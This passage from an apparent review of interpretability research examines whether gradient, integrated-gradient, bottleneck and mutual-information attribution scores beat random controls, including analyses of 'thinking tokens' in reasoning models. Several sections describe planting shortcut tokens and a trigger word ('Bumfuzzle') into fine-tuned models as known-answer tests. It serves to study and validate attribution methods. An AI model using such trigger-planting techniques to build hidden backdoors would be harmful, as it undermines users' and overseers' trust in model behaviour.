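Both values make sense if the planted token usually lands at one end of the ranking or the other. A mean rank of 27 for random rankings implies about 53 tokens per comment. If the planted token is first in 41% of comments and last in the other 59%, the mean rank is $0.41\times1+0.59\times53\approx32$. The same calculation gives 15 for SST2 and 99 for IMDB, where the reported values are 17 and 106. (Bastings and colleagues report random ranks only for the LSTM. BERT probably cuts the texts into slightly more pieces, which would explain why all three estimates are a little low.)

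So input times gradient seems to have given the planted token a large score with an unreliable sign. Ranking by absolute value might well have found the token almost every time, though Bastings and colleagues don't report such a ranking. This would fit the masking results on RoBERTa-base, where the absolute score beat the signed score on all 16 datasets.

**Averaging the slopes.** Bastings and colleagues also tried a gradient score that averages a token's slopes, with their signs, instead of taking a norm. Precision on BERT fell from 0.87 or more to between 0.34 and 0.46. BERT's design makes some such failure almost inevitable. After looking up a token's embedding $\mathbf{e}_t$ and adding information about its position, BERT applies layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of the token's numbers from each of them. Adding the same constant $c$ to all the numbers therefore changes nothing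 further on, so the slopes must add up to zero:

$$\frac{d}{dc}f(\mathbf{e}_t+c\mathbf{1})=\sum_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_{t,i}}=0$$

The average slope is then zero for every token apart from rounding errors, so the ranking only sorts those errors. They are probably larger where the slopes are larger, which would explain why precision stays above chance. Bartička averaged the slopes too, on models related to BERT, so IG's lead in the Czech keyword test is very little evidence against the gradient norm.

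Layer normalization divides its inputs by their spread, so shrinking them all by the same factor barely changes its output. If IG's path from zero shrinks the position information together with the word, the rest of the network receives almost the same input at nearly every point on the path. That may be why IG from zeros has the same precision as input times gradient for BERT on all three datasets.

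### Actors' names and a trigger word

An invented word that always decides the label is an extreme case. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) instead trained GPT-2 to classify IMDB reviews, using a different actor's name as the shortcut for each label. Only 0.3% of the training reviews contained a shortcut name, but inserting the name associated with negative reviews into positive ones lowered accuracy on them from 84% to 54%. The classifier therefore relied heavily on the name, though the name did not decide every review.

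Eshuijs and colleagues then checked whether an attribution method gives the planted name a higher score than a random name in the same place. IG distinguished the two less well than LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on many altered copies of the text. IG also did less well than a new method that traces the classifier's output back to single tokens through its attention. They designed that method after studying how the classifier processes these same names, so the test favors it, but LIME had no such advantage. They used the absolute values of all scores, so an unreliable sign can't explain IG's weaker result.

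IG did worst of five methods in a test on a text-generating model. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model, to reply with one particular Chinese character whenever the prompt contains the word "Bumfuzzle". Their measure compares the total score on that word with the positive scores on the other tokens. They trained one version so strongly that its general abilities suffered. On that version, replacing one token at a time (as leave-one-out does) reached 1.000, while IG reached 0.040. On a less strongly trained version, the values were 0.078 and −0.006.

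Random scores, with either sign equally likely, would average about zero on this measure, so IG's average of 0.040 was hardly better. But the standard deviation was 0.239, so the word got substantial positive scores in some prompts and negative ones in others. Lee and colleagues also used only one reference input, a blank token. Given the results on BERT, a poor value from a single reference input is weak evidence against IG in general.

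### Classifiers with nothing to find

Attributions can also indicate that a model relies on a misleading cue when it doesn't, as Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) found in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested an extreme case by training classifiers on data that contain no signal.

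Kamp and colleagues used three datasets of 20-token texts with random labels. One mixes "table", "the" and periods, another mixes periods and commas, and the third arranges different punctuation marks in random order. They trained BERT and its 2024 successor ModernBERT on 8,000 such texts, with ten random seeds for each combination. As intended, the classifiers did no better than guessing. The researchers then recorded which token each attribution ranked first in 1,000 test texts. If an attribution had no position bias, it should rank each position first in 5% of them.

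To measure the departure from this, they use the Jensen–Shannon distance between the observed shares $p_i$ and the even shares $u_i$:

$$\sqrt{\frac12\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\frac12\sum_i u_i\log_2\frac{u_i}{m_i}},\qquad m_i=\frac{p_i+u_i}{2}$$

The distance is 0 when the two sets of shares are equal and approaches 1 when they hardly overlap. A method that always ranked the first of 20 positions highest would score 0.92. A method that ranked it highest in half the texts, and chose evenly among the other positions in the rest, would score 0.45. Random choices over ten runs would score about 0.02.

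Kamp and colleagues apply this distance in three ways. Aggregate bias pools the ten runs and compares them with even shares. Attribution bias compares one method with the other methods on the same kind of model. The third measure compares runs that differ only in their random seed. For lexical bias, they do the same with types of token instead of positions. These are the aggregate position biases of the gradient-based scores:

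| Score | BERT: words and periods | BERT: periods and commas | BERT: varied marks | ModernBERT: words and periods | ModernBERT: periods and commas | ModernBERT: varied marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Input times gradient | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| IG, not multiplied by the input | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
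| IG, multiplied by the input | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.09 |

The plain gradient had the strongest position bias in five of the six columns, even when the comparison included LIME and a version of SHAP, which both alter the input. It also differed most from the other methods in those five columns. With ModernBERT and strings of periods and commas, it ranked the first token highest far too often. IG without the multiplication had much less position bias, but on the same strings it favored periods over commas.

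Averaged over the methods, lexical bias was higher for ModernBERT than for BERT on all three datasets (0.15 against 0.05 on words and periods, for example), although ModernBERT's position bias was lower or equal. The gradient again had the highest single value, 0.56 for ModernBERT on the varied punctuation marks. In every combination, runs with different seeds differed by more than chance would explain, so part of the bias depends on the random start of training.

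Comprehensiveness and sufficiency showed none of this. On the varied marks, the gradient scored 0.00 on both, and the other methods scored near zero. A sufficiency of zero would normally count as excellent and a comprehensiveness of zero as useless, but here both occur because the classifier's probability barely changes whichever tokens one removes. A random ranking would score about the same, so the usual comparison would correctly show a tie, but it would not show that one of the rankings consistently places the first token at the top.

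Kamp and colleagues expect the bias to come from the attribution methods and not from the classifiers, which is plausible, but the experiment doesn't settle it. Even with random labels, a network's output can depend very slightly on the first token, and the gradient may measure that dependence correctly. Ranking is part of the problem, since some token has to come first even if all the scores are tiny. A user who saw the scores as well as their order might realize that there was nothing to explain.

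Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, got a different result after resetting the final layers of trained BERT-family classifiers to random numbers. They removed tokens in order of their scores until the prediction changed. Gradient and IG rankings needed fewer removals than random ones. Zafar and colleagues count this as a failure of the methods, but the rankings could be right, because random final layers still compute an output from the words, and some words affect it more than others. Their measure is also more sensitive to small effects than comprehensiveness is. If removing a word lowers the predicted class's probability from 0.51 to 0.49, the prediction changes, but comprehensiveness is only 0.02.

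The overlap between top-ranked tokens is more worrying. For the gradient score, the top quarter of tokens overlapped by 68% on average between two classifiers trained from different random starts, and by 69% between a trained classifier and the one with reset layers. (Overlap is the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in at least one, so two random quarters would overlap by about 14%.) For IG, the values were 56% and 50%. The gradient rankings thus seem to depend mostly on the pretrained part of the network and very little on what the final layers learned about the task.

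### From planted words to ordinary text

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* accepts these tests as valid for the classifiers they use, but objects that the results don't generalize. If faithfulness depends on the model and the task, a result on partly artificial data may not hold for the models and datasets people care about. Planted words are also unusual in ways that could affect the scores. The words Bastings and colleagues planted are new vocabulary entries with embeddings learned from a small number of texts, and they always determine the label, which few ordinary words do.

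Kamp and colleagues narrowed this gap with a task in ordinary English. They joined three sentences that each state a cause and an effect, or three that don't, and trained classifiers on all six orders of each triple. The classifiers were nearly perfect. If one sentence in a triple contains the strongest signal, the top-scoring token should fall in each of the three positions equally often. For BERT, it fell in the last sentence slightly too often, especially when the sentences stated no causes. A mild position bias therefore appears in classifiers that have learned a real task, though BERT may actually rely slightly more on the last sentence.

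Zhou and colleagues reply to the objection by treating known-answer tests as necessary conditions, since an attribution should at least highlight a feature that the model can't do without. They recommend testing new methods this way before anyone deploys them. Lee and colleagues concede that results on artificial models may not carry over to real ones, but point out that the right answer is guaranteed only for the artificial ones.

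The reply is convincing for failures but much less so for successes. A score that misses the only informative word in a review is unlikely to find a subtle cue among many, but one that finds "#0" may still miss the subtle cue. Even a failure applies only to the setting that produced it. The gradient norm got only 0.50 on the LSTM but was the best-performing score on BERT, and IG on BERT reached 0.99 when it started from mask tokens but did worse from padding tokens.

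The test is therefore probably most useful when developers run it on their own data. A developer can plant a word in the dataset, train a second copy of the classifier on the altered data, and try the exact score, sign convention and reference input that the real explanations will use. This has the same weakness as retraining, because the copy is not the deployed classifier. But it takes only one additional training run, and Bastings and colleagues needed only 35 hours on specialized chips for all their experiments.

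## Mutual information measured inside the model

Word-label mutual information is computed from the dataset alone, so it is the same for every classifier. Researchers have also applied mutual information to a network's activations, which gives scores that depend on the model. An early method measures how much information about each token BERT's prediction requires. A more recent one measures how closely a reasoning model's internal state is related to the correct answer. Researchers have compared both methods with a random control.

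### Adding noise to BERT

Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, adapted a method from image classification. Let $\mathbf{X}$ be the numbers that one of BERT's layers produces for a text. The method mixes them with random noise $\boldsymbol\epsilon$:

$$\mathbf{T}=\boldsymbol\lambda\odot\mathbf{X}+(\mathbf{1}-\boldsymbol\lambda)\odot\boldsymbol\epsilon$$

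The symbol $\odot$ means that each number has its own weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1. At 1 the number passes through unchanged, and at 0 noise replaces it completely. The noise has the same mean and variance as $\mathbf{X}$, so the later layers still receive numbers of the usual size. For each text, an optimiser looks for the weights that maximise

$$I(\mathbf{Y};\mathbf{T})-\beta\, I(\mathbf{X};\mathbf{T})$$

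where $\mathbf{Y}$ is the label. The first term rewards keeping what the prediction needs, and the second penalises letting information through. The setting $\beta$ determines the size of the penalty, so a larger $\beta$ makes the bottleneck narrower.

Neither term can be calculated exactly. For the first, Jiang and colleagues substitute the classifier's ordinary training loss, which is low when $\mathbf{T}$ still leads to the right label. The second requires $P(\mathbf{T})$, the distribution of the noisy numbers over all possible texts, and there is no formula for that. They replace it with a normal distribution $Q(\mathbf{T})$ that treats all the numbers as independent. The exact relation is

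$$I(\mathbf{X};\mathbf{T})=\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{X}}\big[D_{KL}(P(\mathbf{T}\mid\mathbf{X})\,\|\,Q(\mathbf{T}))\big]-D_{KL}(P(\mathbf{T})\,\|\,Q(\mathbf{T}))$$

$D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is never negative. Dropping the last term therefore cannot lower the result, so the remaining expression is an upper bound on the mutual information. A token's score is the divergence inside the average, calculated for the given text and summed over the token's numbers.

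Because of the bound, the method never understates the total information, averaged over texts. It could still rank the tokens in the wrong order, since it may overestimate the information in some more than in others.

For a single number that lies $z$ standard deviations from the mean, the divergence works out to

$$-\ln(1-\lambda)+\tfrac12\big[(1-\lambda)^2+\lambda^2z^2-1\big]$$

Dividing by $\ln 2$ converts the result to bits. With $\lambda=\tfrac12$, a number one standard deviation from the mean gets 0.64 bits and a number three standard deviations away gets 2.08, although both have the same noise weight. The score therefore reflects both how unusual a token's numbers are and how much noise the prediction tolerates.

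When $\beta$ is tiny, the objective barely rewards adding noise, so all the weights stay near their starting value of 0.993 and the score ranks tokens only by how unusual their numbers are. This fits Jiang and colleagues' observation that setting $\beta$ to $10^{-6}$ or below gave about the same results as using $\mathbf{X}$ itself as the score. For most datasets they set $\beta$ to $10^{-5}$, only ten times higher.

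### The bottleneck against random tokens

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on several datasets, removed the top 11% of tokens from each test text, and recorded how far the probability of the target label fell. They measured this drop on the original classifier, without the bottleneck. MNLI is a task like SNLI, with one test set from the same genres as the training data and one from new genres. In AG News, the task is to classify news articles by topic. RTE is a small inference dataset with 277 test examples.

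| Dataset | Random | IG | LIME | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.011 | 0.090 | 0.038 | 0.229 |
| MNLI, same genres | 0.106 | 0.226 | 0.244 | 0.374 |
| MNLI, new genres | 0.106 | 0.233 | 0.260 | 0.367 |
| AG News | 0.008 | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.029 |
| RTE | 0.012 | 0.043 | 0.014 | 0.059 |

The bottleneck and IG both beat random tokens on every dataset. On IMDB, the drop was 21 times as large for the bottleneck as for random tokens, and eight times as large for IG. On AG News, the bottleneck did worse than IG and LIME. Jiang and colleagues didn't test the plain gradient, so the experiment can't show whether the bottleneck improves on it.

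The lead over IG is less certain than the lead over random rankings. Jiang and colleagues used only 10 points on IG's path because of limited memory, whereas Sundararajan and colleagues recommend 20 to 300. Processing the points in small batches could have avoided the memory limit. Scoring 25,000 texts took about 2 hours with IG and 10 hours with the bottleneck, so IG could have used roughly 50 points in the time the bottleneck took.

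To choose where to place the bottleneck, Jiang and colleagues inserted it after each of BERT's 12 layers in turn and ran the same removal test on 1,000 IMDB test reviews. Layers 1, 8 and 9 gave the best results, and the researchers used layer 9 for every dataset except RTE. They later ranked the methods with the same test, so choosing the layer this way gives the bottleneck an advantage on IMDB, although less clearly on the other datasets.

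Layer 9 scores are also difficult to interpret because, by that depth, BERT has mixed information from the whole text into the numbers at every position. A high score at the position of "film" may reflect the sentiment of a neighbouring "dull", but the removal test still deletes the input word "film". Jiang and colleagues point out that the tokens are still distinct at layer 1, but they don't discuss what this implies for a score taken at layer 9.

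The sign may matter here too. The bottleneck score is never negative, but it should behave more like a signed score than an absolute one. If "dull" counts against the label "positive", replacing it with noise lowers both the loss and the penalty, so the optimiser should remove it and rank it near the bottom. On RoBERTa, signed rankings often produced much larger drops than absolute ones, so a comparison with IG depends on whether the IG scores are signed or absolute, which Jiang and colleagues don't specify.

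### Peaks at "Wait" and "Hmm"

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer, with frequent remarks like "Wait, let me check". In *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked which steps of the working contain information about the correct answer. They studied six open models: QwQ-32B and five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models. The distilled models have 7 to 70 billion parameters and are ordinary Qwen and Llama models trained further on reasoning written by the larger DeepSeek-R1.

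For every token that a model writes, they take the numbers in its last layer, $\mathbf{h}_t$. They also run the correct answer through the model to get $\mathbf{h}_y$. Mutual information is hard to calculate for lists of thousands of numbers, so they use a substitute, the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). It checks whether items that are close together on one variable are also close together on the other:

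$$\text{HSIC}=\frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\operatorname{tr}(K_XHK_YH),\qquad k(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v})=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{v}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The table $K_X$ contains the similarity $k$ between every two of the $n$ items on the first variable, $K_Y$ does the same for the second, and $H$ subtracts the averages. The kernel width $\sigma$ determines how near two items must be to count as similar. If four items form two tight pairs on the first variable and the same pairs on the second, HSIC is 4/9, or about 0.44. If each item has a different partner on the second variable, HSIC is 0.

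This gives one value per token. A value counts as a peak if it exceeds $Q_3+1.5\,(Q_3-Q_1)$, where $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ are the first and third quartiles of the values. On 100 problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions, between 0.5% and 4.8% of tokens were peaks. Qian and colleagues then looked up which word each peak state was about to produce. "So", "Let", "Hmm", "Okay" and "Wait" were common, and they call such words thinking tokens.

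Some of these peaks may be due to chance. In a normal distribution, 0.35% of values lie above the same cut-off, or about 1.8 in 508 tokens. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 2.6 peaks, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 24.5, far above that level. The traces also average at most 512 tokens, so they probably cover only the start of the reasoning on harder problems. QwQ-32B writes about 14,000 tokens per problem on AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics competition.

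Qian and colleagues counted how often each word appears at a peak, but these counts should also be compared with how often each word appears overall, because a common word will appear at many peaks even if it has no special connection with them. For QwQ-32B, the frequent peak words include "To", "the" and "we", which seem typical of ordinary mathematical prose. "Hmm" is harder to explain by overall frequency.

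### What the estimate measures

HSIC is zero for independent variables, but it isn't measured in bits, and its size depends on the kernel width. The formula above gives at most about 1 for any reasonable number of items, but Qian and colleagues report averages as high as 4.0, so they presumably rescaled it. They also don't explain what the $n$ items are. A trace covers a single problem, which supplies only one pair of vectors per token. If the calculation instead pairs up the individual numbers of $\mathbf{h}_t$ and $\mathbf{h}_y$, it measures whether the two vectors have related patterns. That kind of similarity is quite different from how much information a state carries about which of many answers is correct.

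In *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026) repeated the analysis on three of the distilled models and found that the kernel width affects which words appear at the peaks. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and code, most peaks fell on punctuation and spaces when the width was 25 or less. At widths of 100 or more, the peaks fell on words like "So" and "Let". Qian and colleagues searched widths from 50 to 400 but don't give their criterion for choosing one. The connection with thinking words may therefore be partly due to the choice of kernel width.

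Yauw and colleagues also had each model attempt 200 school mathematics problems three times. Only 9% to 28% of the peak tokens that appeared in any run appeared in all three. Their counts can also be used to check whether peaks are associated with correct answers. The figures for problems without peaks come from subtracting the reported counts from the totals.

| Model | Solved in all three runs, with peaks | Solved in all three runs, without peaks |
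|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 101 of 128 (79%) | 58 of 72 (81%) |
| Qwen-14B | 89 of 94 (95%) | 99 of 106 (93%) |
| Llama-8B | 115 of 196 (59%) | 1 of 4 |

The two Qwen models did equally well with and without peaks. At this kernel width, at least, a model doesn't need a peak to solve a problem.

Yauw and colleagues conclude instead that "genuine" solutions have fewer and weaker peaks than "lucky" ones, but this is probably backwards. A problem is genuine only if at least one peak recurs in all three runs, and the lucky group seems to include the 99 problems that Qwen-14B solved three times without any peaks. If so, the genuine group should have more peaks.

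### Information that the model may not use

Even if the estimate is right and a state contains a lot of information about the answer, the model may not use that information.

Qian and colleagues offer a theorem that seems to connect information with performance. If $p_e$ is the probability of a wrong answer, then

$$p_e\le\tfrac12\,\big(H(y)-I_1-I_2-\dots-I_T\big)$$

where $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the correct answer and $I_t$ is the information about it that state $\mathbf{h}_t$ adds to the earlier states. With 2 bits of uncertainty and 1.5 bits of information in all the states together, the error would be at most 25%. But the proof assumes that the model always picks the most probable answer given its states. The bound therefore describes an ideal reader of the states, and a real model can do worse.

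The bound also counts only the information each state adds to earlier ones, whereas each peak is measured from its state alone. If the state at a peak only repeats information from earlier states, its $I_t$ is zero and the bound does not change.

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *IAPO*, use an estimate that avoids some of these problems. They stop the model after each token, append a short prompt that makes it answer at once, and measure how uncertain its answer is. A token's score is the fall in uncertainty from just before the token to just after it:

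$$H(y\mid q,o_{<t})-H(y\mid q,o_{\le t})$$

where $q$ is the question and $o$ the text written so far. This takes account of earlier tokens and reflects what the model can in fact do with the text. However, it concerns the model's own answer, which may be wrong, and a token that makes the model more confident in a mistake gets a high score. He and colleagues use the scores to train models to write shorter reasoning and don't compare them with random scores in a masking test.

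### Blocking a word from being written

Qian and colleagues recognise that a correlation with the answer doesn't show that thinking tokens matter, so they tested what happens when a model can't write some of them. They set the probability of these tokens to zero while the model wrote its working. As a control, they blocked the same number of other tokens, chosen at random. They ran the test on GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH500 and AIME 2024. Blocking thinking tokens lowered accuracy significantly, while blocking random tokens had little or no effect. They plot the accuracies but don't give the numbers.

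This resembles a masking test with a random control, except that masking removes the information in a token already in the text, while blocking a word makes the model write something else. When Qian and colleagues blocked "Wait", models sometimes wrote "But wait" instead, and accuracy occasionally rose as they blocked more words. They take these fluctuations as further support for the importance of thinking tokens. That interpretation seems generous, since a model that can replace a word so easily doesn't depend much on the word itself.

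More importantly, blocking leaves the peak in place. The paper defines $\mathbf{h}_t$ as the state from which the model chooses token $t$, so it is computed before the token is chosen. Setting the probability of "Wait" to zero changes the choice but not the state or the information in it. Later states do change, because the text continues differently. The experiment thus tests whether writing certain words is useful, which Qian and colleagues don't distinguish from the separate question of whether the model uses the information at the peaks.

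### An easy control to beat

The random control has a weakness, which is that the peak words are much more common in mathematical writing than most vocabulary entries. After removing punctuation and single characters, Qian and colleagues list 15 peak words for a related experiment, including "So", "I", "If", "To", "Then" and "But". Most of the more than 100,000 entries in a vocabulary are fragments of words, names, code or text in other languages.

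Qian and colleagues don't state where they drew the random tokens from. Suppose they drew them from a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, of which the model uses 2,000 on a given benchmark. Ten random tokens would then include an average of 0.16 that the model uses there. In most draws the control would change nothing, and the thinking tokens could have a larger effect than the control without being important for reasoning.

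A fair control would match the words for frequency, so that blocking interferes equally often in both conditions. Word frequencies can differ greatly. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that "Wait" occurred an average of 77 times per response in one set of 800 reasoning traces. The control words should also have a similar function. "Wait" and "So" open sentences and direct what follows, unlike a digit or "the". If blocking "So" hurts performance, the reason may be that the model needs some way to begin a conclusion. Qian and colleagues describe matching only the number of tokens.

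### Models that manage without "Wait"

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, blocked a similar set of words and got nearly the opposite result. Their list has 17 entries, including "wait", "hmm", "but", "however", "maybe" and "check", and they also blocked variants such as capitalised forms. These are the accuracies in per cent, averaged over five runs, before and after blocking:

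| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3 → 95.5 | 73.3 → 71.3 | 66.7 → 68.0 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0 → 96.0 | 70.0 → 69.3 | 59.3 → 62.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5 → 96.7 | 81.3 → 83.3 | 66.7 → 64.4 |

Accuracy rose in five cases and fell in four, and the reasoning became 13% to 31% shorter. On a 30-problem competition with five runs, two percentage points equal three answers, so most of these changes could be chance. There is no sign that accuracy collapsed. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) also disputes the favorable view of these words, arguing that they can trap a model in redundant rounds of checking.

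Differences in training may explain much of the disagreement. The three models in the table learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers to practice problems. Wang and colleagues also tested smaller Qwen3 models that had learned from the output of larger ones, and these lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Five of the six models that Qian and colleagues studied had also learned from another model's reasoning. When Kim and colleagues blocked nine expressions of doubt in two of the R1-distilled models, performance fell by around 10%, even though the models used substitutes such as "hold on".

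The word lists also differ. Qian and colleagues' peak words include "So", "Let", "If" and "Therefore", which Wang and colleagues did not block. Part of the damage in the first experiment may have come from losing these ordinary connectives rather than "Wait" and "Hmm". Neither Wang and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues describe a control with random words, so their experiments can't separate the effect of blocking these particular words from that of blocking any frequent word.

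Kim and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They cut off failed solutions from two Qwen3 base models, added a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?", and let the model continue. This rescued around 15% of the failures. When they cut the solutions at 90% of their length and added nothing, almost none recovered. This is fairly good evidence that an added phrase can help, but they didn't test a neutral phrase of similar length, such as "Next, let me continue", to check whether any interruption might get a model out of a repetitive loop.

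Their re-run of the peak analysis, using Qian and colleagues' code, suggests that expressing doubt matters more than the specific word. The mutual information estimate rose around phrases that expressed doubt about the model's earlier work, but not at a "Hmm" without such doubt. The re-run covered only one AIME problem, so the result is tentative and falls short of a replication.

Testing the peaks themselves would require changing the states. Qian and colleagues come closest in another experiment, where they pass the states through one layer a second time whenever the model writes a thinking token. This raised the distilled Llama-8B model's accuracy on AIME 2024 by a relative 20%, equivalent to going from, say, ten solved problems to twelve. They compared it only with the unmodified model. Repeating the layer at equally many random tokens, matched for how often they occur, would show whether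 the choice of tokens contributed to the gain.

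## Large language models and their prompts

Llama, Mistral and Gemma are autoregressive, or decoder-only, models, which predict each token of an answer from the prompt and the tokens already generated. Token scores are harder to test on these models than on a classifier of film reviews, because one answer involves many predictions and the models usually have no trained mask token to hide part of a prompt.

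### One answer, many predictions

Take a prompt of 200 tokens and an answer of 100. Scoring every prompt token at every step gives 20,000 scores, and scoring the answer tokens already written gives another 4,950. To rank the prompt tokens, one has to combine these scores somehow. The log probability of the whole answer $\mathbf{r}$ given the prompt $\mathbf{p}$ suggests a way, because it is a sum over the steps:

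$$\log P(\mathbf{r}\mid\mathbf{p})=\sum_t \log P(r_t\mid\mathbf{p},\mathbf{r}_{<t})$$

Here $\mathbf{r}_{<t}$ is the part of the answer written before step $t$. The slope of a sum is the sum of the slopes, so adding up the IG scores of the separate steps gives the same result as calculating IG once for the whole answer. This is also true of input times gradient, but not of the gradient score. If a prompt token has a slope of +1 at one step and −1 at the next, its slope for the two steps together is 0, while its two gradient scores add up to 2. Two papers could therefore both report gradient scores for the same answer but rank the prompt's tokens differently, depending on how they combine the steps.

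Huang and Chan mostly avoid the problem on classification prompts, where they explain only the label word, such as "Positive". For longer answers, they run their test at every fifth generated token and average the results.

Other researchers explain the difference between the logit of the token the model chose and the logit of a particular alternative, called the foil. Such a contrastive explanation shows, for example, why the model wrote "Positive" rather than "Negative". Anything that supports both words equally, such as an instruction to answer in one word, cancels out.

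### Soft masking

An ordinary masking test uses only the order of the scores. The test that Huang and Chan adapt, from earlier work by Zhao and Shan, uses their sizes too:

1. Put the scores on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. Keep each prompt token with a probability equal to its score, and replace the embeddings of the other tokens with zeros.
3. Run the model on the damaged prompt and compare its next-token probabilities with the original ones.
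4. Repeat with fresh random draws (15 in this case) and average.

The comparison in the third step uses the Hellinger distance,

$$H(P,Q)=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\sum_i\left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\right)^2}$$

which is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 for probabilities with no overlap. Let $D_{\text{keep}}$ be the distance after this procedure, $D_{\text{drop}}$ the distance when each token's score is instead its probability of being *dropped*, and $D_0$ the distance when the whole prompt is zeros. Then

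$$\text{soft sufficiency}=\frac{\max(0,\,D_0-D_{\text{keep}})}{D_0},\qquad \text{soft comprehensiveness}=\frac{D_{\text{drop}}}{D_0}$$

Higher values are better for both metrics. Suppose a model gives "Positive" a probability of 0.9 and "Negative" 0.1. With only the kept tokens, it gives 0.5 to each, and with a prompt of zeros, it gives 0.2 and 0.8. The distances from the original output are 0.32 and 0.54, so soft sufficiency is 0.40.

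A method that gives tokens higher scores keeps more of the prompt, which alone can raise its sufficiency. If one method scores four tokens 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, and another gives them the squares of those scores (0.81, 0.36, 0.09 and 0.04), both rank the tokens identically, but the first keeps 2 tokens on average and the second keeps 1.3.

Huang and Chan therefore choose a target share $\pi$ and raise all of a method's scores to whatever power $\alpha$ makes their average equal to it:

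$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

For a target of 0.325, the first method in the example gets a power of 2 and the second gets a power of 1. After that, their scores are the same. The researchers repeat the test for every $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05 and report the area under the resulting curve.

The control fixes only the expected number of surviving tokens. A method that scores half the tokens near 1 and the rest near 0 keeps as much text as one that scores every token 0.5, but the second method chooses its tokens no better than chance. The test is meant to capture that difference. Signed scores introduce an unwanted difference, because a probability can't be negative and the scores must be converted before the test can use them. Huang and Chan don't describe their conversion. Their values for the gradient score and input times gradient are nearly identical on most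 datasets, which would be odd if one kept its sign.

The random control assigns each token a score drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Averaged over many draws, every token has the same chance $\pi$ of being kept, so the control amounts to random masking with a matched expected size.

### Before and after the control

These are the results for film reviews from IMDB with Llama-3.1-8B:

| | Random | Gradient | Input times gradient | IG |
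|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words kept on average, no control | 80 | 21 | 19 | 18 |
| Soft sufficiency, no control | 0.132 | 0.087 | 0.086 | 0.089 |
| Soft sufficiency, controlled | 0.551 | 0.568 | 0.570 | 0.585 |
| Soft comprehensiveness, no control | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| Soft comprehensiveness, controlled | 0.412 | 0.399 | 0.402 | 0.410 |

The controlled values are areas under a curve, so numbers can be compared only within a row. Without the control, random scores look about 50% better than any gradient-based score on sufficiency, but they also keep about four times as many words. When all methods keep the same share of words, every gradient-based score does better than random scores on sufficiency. On comprehensiveness, random scores remain slightly better even with the control.

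The controlled results below are averaged over five datasets: IMDB, SST2, BoolQ, and two that call for free text, TellMeWhy and WikiBio.

| Model | Measure | Random | Gradient | Input times gradient | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sufficiency | 0.427 | 0.500 | 0.504 | 0.504 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Comprehensiveness | 0.779 | 0.878 | 0.878 | 0.864 |
| Mistral-7B | Sufficiency | 0.365 | 0.467 | 0.467 | 0.458 |
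| Mistral-7B | Comprehensiveness | 0.499 | 0.490 | 0.493 | 0.499 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Sufficiency | 0.510 | 0.603 | 0.595 | 0.601 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Comprehensiveness | 0.377 | 0.385 | 0.372 | 0.366 |

The gradient-based scores beat random rankings on sufficiency in 43 of the 45 combinations of score, model and dataset, but on comprehensiveness in only 23, about what chance would give. Huang and Chan report no confidence intervals, so gaps of 0.01 in either direction mean little.

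On comprehensiveness, the gradient score clearly beats random scores only for Llama-3.1-8B. Much of that lead comes from BoolQ, where the gradient score gets 2.22 and random scores get 1.89. Without BoolQ, the lead shrinks from 0.10 to 0.04. A value above 1 means that the damaged prompt moved the output further than a prompt of zeros did. Since the Hellinger distance can't exceed 1, a ratio of 2.22 requires a $D_0$ of at most 0.45. Perhaps $D_0$ is small because the model tends to answer "true" to a prompt of zeros, and "true" is often its original answer too.

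The pattern is the same in a conventional test that adds or removes whole tokens in steps of 5%. Huang and Chan count how often the prediction differs from the original on the three classification datasets. When they add the top-ranked tokens first, lower is better, and with Llama-3.1-8B the gradient-based scores average 0.144 to 0.153, compared with 0.213 for random rankings. When they remove those tokens first, higher is better, and the gradient-based scores average 0.245 to 0.265, compared with 0.231 for random rankings. However, the gradient score and IG do slightly worse than random in the removal test on IMDB and SST2.

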